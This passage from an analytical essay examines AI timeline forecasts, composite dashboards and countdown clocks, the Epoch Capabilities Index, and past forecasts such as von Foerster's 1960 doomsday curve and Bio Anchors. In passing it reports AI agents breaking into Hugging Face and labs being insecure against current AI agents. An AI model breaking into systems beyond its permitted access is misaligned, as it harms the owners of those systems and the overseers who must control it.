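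His other reason was that the model assumes training data will improve in step with algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little, at least where synthetic data is a poor substitute for real data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

The model gave a later date for the Automated Coder than Kokotajlo expected. His intuition was that it was at most five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He trusted this intuition to some extent because it had worked well in earlier forecasts, but he decided that it was probably wrong this time. He mostly followed the model because he trusted no other single method more. He kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions, with a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

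These corrections differ because Lifland expected the model's unknown mistakes to make the date too early, while Kokotajlo allowed for large errors in either direction. Less than a year later, Lifland and his colleagues all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. That is close to mid-2027, Lifland's earlier 10th percentile for the easier milestone. Their new forecast may also be wrong, but it shows that a past mistake in one direction is weak evidence about the direction of the next.

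Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was also a correction. The model gave him 70% by then and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He didn't use a formula, but he would get the same figures by giving the model three-quarters of the weight and the rest to some unknown alternative with a 30% chance by 2030 and about 50% by 2035. Readers who think that alternative is too pessimistic, or that it deserves more than a quarter of the weight, can change the numbers accordingly.

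Halstead also added a correction inside the simulation for research steps that nobody had thought to model. In each run, there was a 25% chance that the next stage, from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, would have to last at least six months. Allowing for such steps was reasonable, because the AI Futures Project had only recently noticed that its model ignored the time needed to retrain an AI after finding a better algorithm.

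### Eight parameters or thirty-three

Kwa argues that a model with many parameters can be more accurate, but may also be more sensitive to its assumptions, fit past data too closely and be harder to understand. His own model has eight parameters, and he built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. A reader can work through one year of it on paper and see which number is responsible for the result.

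A model with few parameters can still rest on many assumptions, though. Kwa leaves out research taste, which amounts to assuming that it won't change the date much before AI research is almost fully automated. The larger model makes that assumption explicit, so a critic can change it, but it requires several more guesses. The simple model is better for estimating the date of coding automation, where the extra detail seems to matter little. It is no use for estimating the acceleration afterwards, as Kwa says, because research taste may account for most of it.

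He concludes from his median of 2032 that the larger model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". That is fair for the details he removed, such as exactly how far labour can replace compute. But the models' agreement is much weaker evidence for the date, because he borrowed equations as well as numbers from the larger model. In both models, automation follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute and software gets harder to improve at a steady rate, so if either assumption is wrong, both dates are wrong.

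Suppose a model has a 75% chance of giving a date before 2033 if the milestone will arrive by then, and a 25% chance if it won't. One early date then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and early dates from two independent models have a combined ratio of 9. But if shared assumptions make the second model repeat the first one's answer half the time, the combined ratio is only 4.2, and most of the second model's apparent value as evidence is lost.

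Methods with less in common provide a better check. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give 2034 for human-level AI, based partly on comparisons with the human brain instead of coding tests. A cruder method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which in late 2025 was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1x a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. These dates are close to Kwa's, though they rest on different evidence and refer to different milestones. But all three methods assume that investment in AI keeps growing for years, so their dates would be too early if a financial crash ended that growth.

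## How composite dashboards and countdown clocks are built

A composite dashboard is also a model, usually one equation that combines several indicators into a single number. Its designer chooses which indicators to include, how to put them on a common scale, how much weight to give each, what counts as the end point, and when to change the reading. Anyone can rerun a published simulation with different settings, but many dashboards show only the result of these choices.

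### One set of indicators, four countdowns

Suppose a dashboard combines three indicators, which are at 90, 60 and 20 out of 100. With equal weights, the reading is 57. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 74. The designer could also use the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product), which gives 48. If the milestone needs all three indicators to reach 100, the number to watch is the lowest, 20.

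The methods differ in how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The parameter ρ controls this in the AI Futures Model. In an equally weighted average, adding ten points to any indicator raises the reading by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, doubling the weakest indicator from 20 to 40 raises the reading to 60, while raising the strongest from 90 to 100 adds less than two points.

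The readings diverge further when someone turns them into a countdown. If the indicators stood at 80, 50 and 18 a year ago, and each reading keeps rising by the same number of points a year, the waits are:

| Method | A year ago | Now | Years until 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 65 | 74 | 2.8 |
| Equal weights | 49 | 57 | 5.9 |
| Geometric mean | 42 | 48 | 8.7 |
| Lowest indicator | 18 | 20 | 40 |

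The shortest wait is also impossible if the scales end at 100. The first indicator reaches 100 in one year and the second in four, so after that only the third can raise the reading. With the unequal weights, the dashboard would show 93 after four years and take another 36 years to reach 100.

Scaling can matter as much as weighting. METR's best 80% time horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. If the end point is a work-year of 2,000 hours, that is 0.2% of the way on a linear scale, 45% on a logarithmic scale that starts at one minute, and 59% on one that starts at one second. A logarithmic scale suits a quantity that grows by doubling, but the designer still has to choose the starting point, which no measurement can settle.

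### A clock that has reached 100%

AGI.CLOCK, a website that fetches new benchmark scores every day, publishes most of these choices. It compares the best AI score on each of six benchmarks with a threshold for expert humans, caps progress on each at 100%, and takes a weighted average. In June 2026 the average was 100%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best AI score | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
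| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 85% | 85% |
| SWE-Bench | Fixing real software bugs | 95% | 92% |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 47.6% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 94.6% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge | 89.6% | 85% |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 91.6% | 78% |

The site describes its weights as reflecting "uniqueness and replacement difficulty" but doesn't list them. By June the weights had no effect on the composite score, because all six benchmark scores were 100. The composite still depended heavily on the thresholds. On FrontierMath, AI had scored nine times the threshold while failing more than half the problems. If every threshold were a perfect score, equal weights would have given a composite of 84%. The site also defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as surpassing all six thresholds, yet the displayed score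 on ARC-AGI-2 only equals its threshold.

The larger problem is inferring general intelligence from six tests. *AI Measurement Science*, from a Stanford group, argues that average accuracy on a dataset tells us little about why a model succeeds or how its abilities extend beyond the test. Two months after the clock reached 100%, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers only about twice as productive. An AI better than experts at software engineering in general would have raised productivity more than that. The index also can't go above 100%, so it won't register progress after June 2026 unless somebody adds harder benchmarks.

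### A percentage set by judgement

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2026) gives progress toward AGI as a percentage. Alan Thompson, an AI consultant, raises the percentage when he thinks a new system has brought AGI closer. He gives a reason for each change but doesn't use a formula. He requires AGI to match the average person, including physically, so his landmarks include a robot controlled by a language model (around 60%) and a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee (around 80%).

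In July 2026 Thompson moved the countdown from 97% to 98% in response to Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind system that controls whole humanoid robots. It screwed in a light bulb 36% of the time. Thompson noted that this is below ordinary human reliability and that another of his tests, assembling IKEA furniture, had not yet been passed.

The countdown rose 19 points between June 2024 and July 2025, then only 4 in the following year. AI progress in general slowed much less. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 17 points in the first period and 15 in the second, according to Epoch AI. Most of Thompson's recent increases were for robots, which improve at a different rate from AI in general. Like the imaginary dashboard stuck at 93, his countdown has a high reading, but its slowest indicator determines when it ends.

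A model's score depends heavily on the scale's end point, as Thompson's dispute with a rival scale shows. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 58%. Thompson had given 48% to GPT-4 and 88% to OpenAI's o3, which he considers comparable to GPT-5. He objects that their end point is a highly proficient, well-educated person instead of an average one, that they rely on a disputed theory of human intelligence, and that they leave out physical abilities. Leaving out physical abilities can't explain their lower scores, because GPT-5 has no body and should have scored higher without physical tests.

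Frontier Watch's Singularity Index is an attempt to make such judgements more systematic. It combines measured capability signals with structured expert opinion to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the distance to superintelligence AI has covered. Frontier Watch reports how far the experts disagree and acknowledges that it has not sharply defined the end point. The early reading was preliminary because the first full round of expert answers was unfinished at launch. Asking more experts would reduce the influence of any one person, but a score of 0.5 has no clear meaning until somebody specifies the end point. Two experts who agree about today's AI could give different scores because they imagine different superintelligences.

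### A clock that is meant as a warning

The *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD, is modeled on the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of nuclear danger. Midnight is the point at which AI operating without human oversight could do significant harm. IMD set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. In March 2026 it moved the clock from 20 minutes to 18, where it remained in early September.

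IMD tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with desk research and expert opinion. It uses these sources to assess AI's sophistication, autonomy and ability to act in the physical world. It does not publish the weights of these three dimensions or a rule for converting them into minutes on its clock.

The clock also combines progress in AI with the state of regulation. IMD (2026) explained the March move by citing four major model releases in 25 days, the spread of AI agents through ordinary businesses, humanoid robots and military use. It also cited the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards, and the start of enforcement of Europe's AI law, which presumably counted in the opposite direction. Outsiders can't tell how far each development moved the clock, or whether technology alone would have moved it. A forecaster therefore can't treat the two minutes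 as a measure of AI progress.

It is also unclear how IMD decides when to move the clock. In March IMD said that the next move would depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds, such as coordinating with other AI systems and acting more independently in complex environments. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which looks relevant. The clock hadn't moved by early September, perhaps because IMD thought the incident unimportant or hadn't yet done its next review.

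In its defence, IMD says it does not claim to predict anything, and it compares predicting uncontrolled AGI to betting on a lottery when "we're not even sure if a ticket exists". The clock is meant to help the public, policymakers and business leaders understand a risk, and its numbers to draw attention to trends and start discussions. As a warning, the clock doesn't need exact weights, and the written explanation that accompanies each move is probably more useful than the minutes. But IMD also calls its approach more rigorous than experts' subjective predictions, which is hard to accept when nobody outside IMD can reproduce a reading.

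Because the clock is measured in minutes, readers may still take it for a countdown. It moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight in August 2028. At the pace of its latest move, two minutes in about six months, it would reach midnight in September 2030, though IMD endorses neither date.

Thompson's readers have made this kind of calculation. His page reproduces four extrapolations of his percentages, all made in 2023. One reader had GPT-4 extend the trend, which gave 18 July 2025 in June and 26 January 2025 when he repeated it in December. Two others got July and October 2026. By the end of July 2026, three of the four dates had passed and the countdown was still at 98%. These few enthusiasts don't show how the public reads such displays, but they do show that a maker's caution doesn't stop people from deriving dates. IMD could test its own clock by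 giving two groups the same written assessment, showing the clock to only one, and asking both when they expect uncontrolled AGI. If the group that saw the clock gave earlier dates, the clock would be working as a forecast, even if IMD doesn't intend it as one.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no hand-set weights and has no end point. Epoch AI compares it to chess, where players have ratings and so do puzzles. It uses the formula introduced earlier for comparing models across benchmarks:

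score = σ(α × (C − D))

A computer estimates every model's capability (C) and every benchmark's difficulty (D) and slope (α) together. It uses only the scores, not release dates, developers or compute.

This method can compare two models that never took the same test. Take two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 20 points above the old model, because σ(0.1 × 20) is 0.88. The second model scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 20 points above the second model's capability. If a new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is 40 points above the old model. Real scores never agree this neatly, so the computer calculates the values that best fit all of them.

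The slopes correct a distortion in ordinary averages. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The capability gain is the same, but a dashboard that averaged raw scores would count more than twice as much progress on ARC-AGI.

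Benchmarks with steep slopes and a difficulty close to a model's level have the most influence on its score. Tests that every leading model passes hardly affect how those models compare with each other. People still choose which benchmarks to include, and Epoch AI looks for diverse, economically valuable and widely used tests that the best models haven't yet mastered.

A single score can hide differences that matter to a forecaster. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. The software engineering comparison matters more for forecasting the Automated Coder.

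In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model for the ECI. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the new method estimates uncertainty better. Epoch AI can now say, for example, that Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

In the new method, the S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Epoch AI avoids this by treating perfect scores as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would imply 92. A model's other scores moderate the estimate, so the final effect is much smaller. Still, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the choice of cut-off affects the results.

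### Why a rising index is not a distance

Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above Astra. They note that this is above the trend but is only one data point. The trend that Epoch AI had fitted in September gave about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of that range. Part of the gap may come from recalculation, since Astra's own score rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November, and three points equal two and a half months of progress at the trend rate.

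The trend alone doesn't give a date for transformative AI, because the index has no maximum and no score that marks a milestone. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and says the absolute values are meaningless by themselves. If it had chosen 1,300 and 1,500, the same progress would be measured as 140 points a year.

A forecaster can take an end point from another measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months. Getting from the 80% horizon of May 2026 to a work-year takes 9.3 doublings, or about 46 points, which gives the autumn of 2029. This is a time-horizon forecast in other units, so it still depends on which horizon the forecaster chooses and can't independently check a forecast made from time horizons.

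Even the straightness of the line is partly a matter of choice. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. The index's own formula supports the objection. Define a new measure of capability, K, which doubles every five points, so that K = 2^(C/5), and convert difficulty in the same way to M = 2^(D/5). The formula becomes

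score ÷ (1 − score) = (K ÷ M)^k, where k = 5α ÷ ln 2

Both versions predict exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result could show that one is better than the other. Yet the same test results look like steady progress when measured by C, which grows by 14 points a year, and like an explosion when measured by K, which grows sevenfold a year. The new equation also has the same form as the one for METR's time horizon, with M in place of the length of the task.

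A sudden change of pace is more informative, because a sharp bend appears on both scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the method to detect rapid accelerations, such as one caused by AI automating its own research. The index is better suited to this than to measuring how far AI still has to go, because it could keep rising by 14 points a year while AI lacked some ability that a transformed economy needs and no benchmark tests.

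### Forecasts on one page

Other dashboards collect people's forecasts instead of measurements. Metaculus pools its forecasters' estimates, Manifold runs markets in play money, and traders on the American exchange Kalshi bet real money. Showing their numbers side by side is useful, but combining them is risky because each question has its own rules for what counts as a "yes".

A site might average the median dates from three forecasting questions. The first is about when an AI will pass a set of difficult exams, and its median is 2028. The second also requires a robot that can assemble furniture, and its median is 2032. The third is about when a major company will announce that it has built AGI, and its median is 2036. The average is 2032, but it is not a forecast of when any particular event will happen. If an AI passes the exams in 2027, the first question closes and the site drops it.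 The average of the other two is 2034, so progress in AI has moved the displayed date two years later. The third date could also change for legal or commercial reasons without any change in the technology.

Averaging probabilities for a fixed year has the same defect. If the three questions have chances of 70%, 40% and 10% by 2030, the average is 40%, but that isn't the probability of any particular event. Showing the questions separately, with their rules, keeps the information that averaging loses. For instance, the gap between the first two indicates how much longer forecasters expect the robot to take.

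The meaning of a single question can also change while people are betting on it. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is settled by the highest score that Epoch AI reports at the end of the year. Before Fable 5.2 came out, traders gave a 28% chance to a score between 170 and 175 and 26% to one between 175 and 180. Under the rules, Epoch AI's latest official scores count even if its method changes, but the person who settles the question can adjust them if their meaning has changed. Epoch AI's new method shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The record is 174, so another shift of that size could move the top score into a different range and change which bets win.

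## How earlier model dates compare with events

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an Automated Coder in 2028, although Manifold will settle its market on the Epoch index at the end of the year. Until the forecast milestones arrive or fail to arrive, critics can only check whether a model's inputs grew as fast as the modellers assumed, whether its predictions for the years in between came true, and how far its date moves when the modellers revise it. A model can do well on all of these and still be badly wrong about the final milestone, as happened with one famous forecast made long before modern AI.

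### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of the world's population over two thousand years and fitted a hyperbola to them. They reasoned that crowding makes animals compete, which slows their growth, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population grows faster. Their curve was

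N(t) = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k

N is the population at time t, K sets the scale, and t₀ is the date when N becomes infinite. The best fit put t₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and k at 0.99. Because k is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time half of the remaining years pass, so the curve has a fixed end date, like the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026), von Foerster chose the exact day, a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday, rather than taking it from the formula.

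The curve appeared to fit very well, with a typical error of about 7% over a period in which it rises almost thirtyfold. The predicted date also seemed to stabilize as data accumulated. The authors estimated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

For a generation, the forecast went on looking good:

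| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | Just over 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

According to Berliner Zeitung, the historian Alan MacEachern found that the curve was closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many of the experts' projections, and that the population fell below it only around 1993. Umpleby, who keeps a list of responses to the paper, published an update in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

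By then the forecast had failed, though the population totals didn't show it. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by 25%, not the 32% the formula predicted. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the all-time peak in population growth to the early 1960s, soon after the paper came out. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," he says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

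The population figures were sound, but the formula's structure was wrong. Dean Spears, an economic demographer, explains in the same article that the population boomed because fewer children died, not because people had more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer. The formula treated a one-time change as a feedback loop that would continue forever. Kronen Zeitung's *Berechnung von 1960* (2026) reports that critics in the 1960s had raised an even simpler objection, that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy.

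The paper predicted an infinite population only if growth continued as before, and it proposed that governments prevent this by cutting the birth rate to about half. The world's birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. Forecasts that assume no slowdown in AI can be defended in the same way, as predictions of what happens only if growth continues.

### Forecasts from the human brain

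The oldest quantitative forecasts of human-level AI compare computers with the brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and when computers would match that rate. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each used the same approach and predicted the late 2020s.

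The AI Futures Project considers this record surprisingly good compared with what most people at the time would probably have predicted. That is generous to Moravec, whose first date passed sixteen years ago and whose second date was thirty years after the first. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not come yet, and nobody measured what their contemporaries would have predicted.

Moravec may have started from too low an estimate of the brain's computing speed. His method also had a gap, because a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, which takes vastly more arithmetic than running the finished system for a second. Kurzweil's version has the same gap, so he would need some luck to be right.

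Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with human abilities. She averaged several estimates based on biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and worked out when developers could afford that much computation, counting better algorithms as extra compute. Her median was about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the speed-up from AI doing AI research, which brought the median forward to about 2040. Published accounts of each median differ by about three years. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, gives 2053 and 2043.

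### The number that was wrong

According to that retrospective, which draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7x a year, with 3.6x coming from physical compute (the repeated number is a coincidence) and 3.0x from better algorithms. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation. They made a small error by not allowing for longer training runs, and a large one by assuming that algorithms would improve about 1.3x a year instead of 3x.

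Cotra had relied mainly on a paper about image recognition. The paper measured how much computation it took to retrain six systems from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7x improvement a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one, but not yet on transformative AI. She also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

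Without that adjustment, effective compute would have grown about 4.7x a year in her model, still less than half the true rate. Most of the error came from the choice of task. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

The waiting-time formula used earlier for effective compute shows how much the mistake changed the predicted wait. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and Davidson's model put the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, which reran his model with newer data, lowered that requirement to about 10³². The table assumes steady growth from GPT-3 and leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

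| Computation required | Growth of 3.6x a year | Growth of 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10³² | 2036 | 2029 |

The correction to the growth rate is based on measurements and by itself moves the date more than ten years earlier. Lowering the requirement alone moves it seven years earlier, but the evidence for doing so is much weaker. *Takeoff Speeds Update* inferred the lower figure from a judgement that AI could already automate roughly 1–10% of AI research tasks. With both changes, and slightly different growth rates from those in the table, its mean date for full automation of the economy is 2030. Its conservative scenario gives 2035.

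### Did the structure hold?

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's structure was mostly right and that one bad estimate ruined the forecast. Progress did come from compute and stay fairly smooth. By early 2026 there had been no paradigm shift of the kind that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had expected to make her calculation irrelevant. Her odder biological comparisons did little harm because the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out.

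But the retrospective's main test of the model's structure is whether, with better numbers, it gives the date people now expect. It gives 2030, "which matches the current vibes". Those expectations could also be wrong, and von Foerster's structure would have passed the same test in 1975.

There is also some doubt that a single number explains the miss. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that in 2022, when Cotra revised her own date to 2040, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The case has also weakened for an assumption all these models share, that training compute can be treated as one number that determines capability. The AI Futures Project now calls this increasingly doubtful. GPT-5, for example, was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks despite using less training compute.

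Cotra's model also understated its uncertainty, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the reason about two years after her report. The model used single values for how fast computing prices would fall and algorithms would improve, when it should have used distributions. He also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. The blogger Nostalgebraist had made a related complaint that a model with many parts can depend almost entirely on one or two of them, though he was more worried about the price of chips.

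### How to grade a scenario

*AI 2027* is easier to check than a single date because it describes events month by month, with numbers. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, also grades it, and expresses the result as a pace. In its simplest form, the calculation is

pace = time the scenario takes to make the same progress ÷ time that actually passed

As with dashboards, the choice of scale affects the result. Suppose the scenario has a quantity growing from 10 to 80 in a year, which is three doublings, and the real quantity reaches 40. It has doubled twice, which takes eight months in the scenario, so the pace is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. On a linear scale, it has risen 30 of the 70 points, so the pace is 43%.

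The starting value can matter even more. A scenario might have coding uplift rise from 1.2 to 1.8 in a year, while real uplift rises from 1.05 to 1.2. Uplift minus one doubles twice in both cases, so real growth is on schedule. But real uplift has only reached the scenario's starting value, so a grader who compares levels would report a pace of zero.

*AI 2027* came out before METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, and the forecasters later decided that their estimate of AI uplift for early 2025 had been too high. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that this arguably makes the grade for uplift unfairly harsh. It is also a reason to look at the separate grades and not just the average.

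The AI Futures Project put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% and was still using that figure in April 2026. By August it had raised its estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo's own figure was about 75%. Faster progress may not explain the whole rise, because the project had also changed the set of predictions it graded. It dropped its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and began grading the uplift from public and internal models separately. It calls these changes minor. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable, but it means that grades given several months apart are not fully comparable.

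A pace gives a date if one assumes that it will continue:

arrival = April 2025 + (months the scenario takes ÷ pace)

The project's August dates were mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and early 2028 at 60%. They imply that the scenario reaches an Automated Coder in about 20 months, around December 2026. At 90%, the date would be February 2027. The 75% date moves four months later, to the end of October 2027, if one instead matches the milestone to the passage set in March 2027, when the scenario's leading company starts to deploy superhuman coders widely.

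Von Foerster's forecast shows the danger of assuming that a pace will continue. The world reached five billion people in 1987, while his formula gives late 1989. Counting from publication, the population had grown in less than 27 years by as much as the formula predicted for 29, or at about 109% of the predicted pace. Anyone who expected that pace to continue would have moved doomsday up to about 2021, even though growth had already been slowing for two decades. A grader can catch this error by also checking whether the latest year's growth kept up with the scenario.

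### The parts without numbers

Some of *AI 2027* can only be graded qualitatively. The AI Futures Project counts the section on mid-2026 as more of a miss. In that section, China merges its AI companies' projects and makes acquiring chips an overriding priority, but neither has happened as far as the project knows. The scenario also has the leading company secure by then against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are that secure, because they are not yet secure against current AI agents, though it thinks they may look better if only protection against theft of model files counts. However, the scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a gap of about seven months.

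FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives a more favorable assessment, though its author admits that he can't measure how many of a story's details came true. This assessment isn't independent either, because staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the scenario's timelines. In one of its better examples, the scenario describes an AI that is trained to write code and becomes a good hacker as a side effect. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and said this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

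Whether another example counts as a match depends much more on the reader's judgment. In the scenario, the government sidelines individual AI safety sympathisers in 2027. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the order. FutureSearch treats this as a parallel because in both cases the government regards safety commitments as disloyalty. A strict grader would say that the scenario got the target and the year wrong and didn't include a lawsuit.

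### How the forecasters' dates moved

The AI Futures Project's medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier again:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Before 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | No update |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2031 |

The first row is about the superhuman coder. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, the later rows are about the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to achieve, so the delay during 2025 was a little larger than it looks.

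The forecast moved later in 2025 mainly because of improvements to the AI Futures Project's model, which the group said that December had changed its views more than new evidence had. FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo also cited slightly slower progress than he had expected, but the forecast changed much more than the world did. The median was therefore a misleading gauge of AI progress, since the table alone might suggest that progress disappointed in 2025 and recovered in 2026.

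Events explain more of the April 2026 revision. METR had released its revised time horizons, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

These two changes are different kinds of evidence. On a plain exponential curve starting from the 3.1-hour horizon of May 2026, the shorter doubling time brings forward the date of reaching a three-year threshold by about 16 months, and lowering the threshold to one year brings it forward by about six more. This calculation is much simpler than the project's model, but it suggests that more than a quarter of the total shift came from one forecaster's changed impression of how good a coder has to be.

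The medians moved only slightly earlier in August. They moved more in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, when Lifland and his colleagues came to expect the harder Superhuman AI Researcher milestone in 2027.

It is not a fault that the forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. A date that slipped by one year every year would be much more worrying, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. The size of the 2025 revision is more of a problem, because the change came mainly from equations that the forecasters could have questioned before publication.

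FutureSearch changed its date the least. Its forecasters had expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to cause delays, and by January 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved towards its view. FutureSearch then moved its own date forward by a year. A steady date isn't necessarily accurate, since a forecaster who ignored the evidence would have an even steadier one.

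### Surveys and prediction sites

Surveys and prediction sites provide a comparison with forecasts from models. Their dates are mostly later, and they disagree with each other at least as much as the models do:

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI academics, 2023 survey | Machines better than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Panel of 43 superforecasters | AGI | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 |
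| Metaculus, February 2026 | "General AI" | 50% by July 2033 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 50% by February 2028 |

These figures come from *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of forecasting world events, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project notes that the academics' answers also changed greatly with the form of the question. They gave different forecasts when asked for the probability that a milestone would arrive by a given year than when asked for the year by which its arrival would reach a given probability.

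None of these forecasts has failed yet. If there is no human-level AI by the end of 2027, the academics will have been right to call it unlikely, but their 2047 median will still be untested. The best evidence about the panels so far comes from questions about shorter periods. *Futures of Intelligence* cites a retrospective which found that experts and superforecasters both consistently underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. Specialists who build forecasting models can also underestimate progress. Cotra's 2020 date was too late by today's expectations. In January 2026 she extrapolated METR's trend, and later that year she concluded that she had underestimated AI again.

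The panels' record of underestimating AI progress on benchmarks is a reason to move their dates earlier, but it is unclear by how much. AI has often passed a benchmark without gaining the general ability that people expected to come with it, so the panels could be too late in their benchmark forecasts and still be about right on how long it takes to automate whole jobs. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on much shorter-range questions, and nobody has had time to build a record on 20-year ones.

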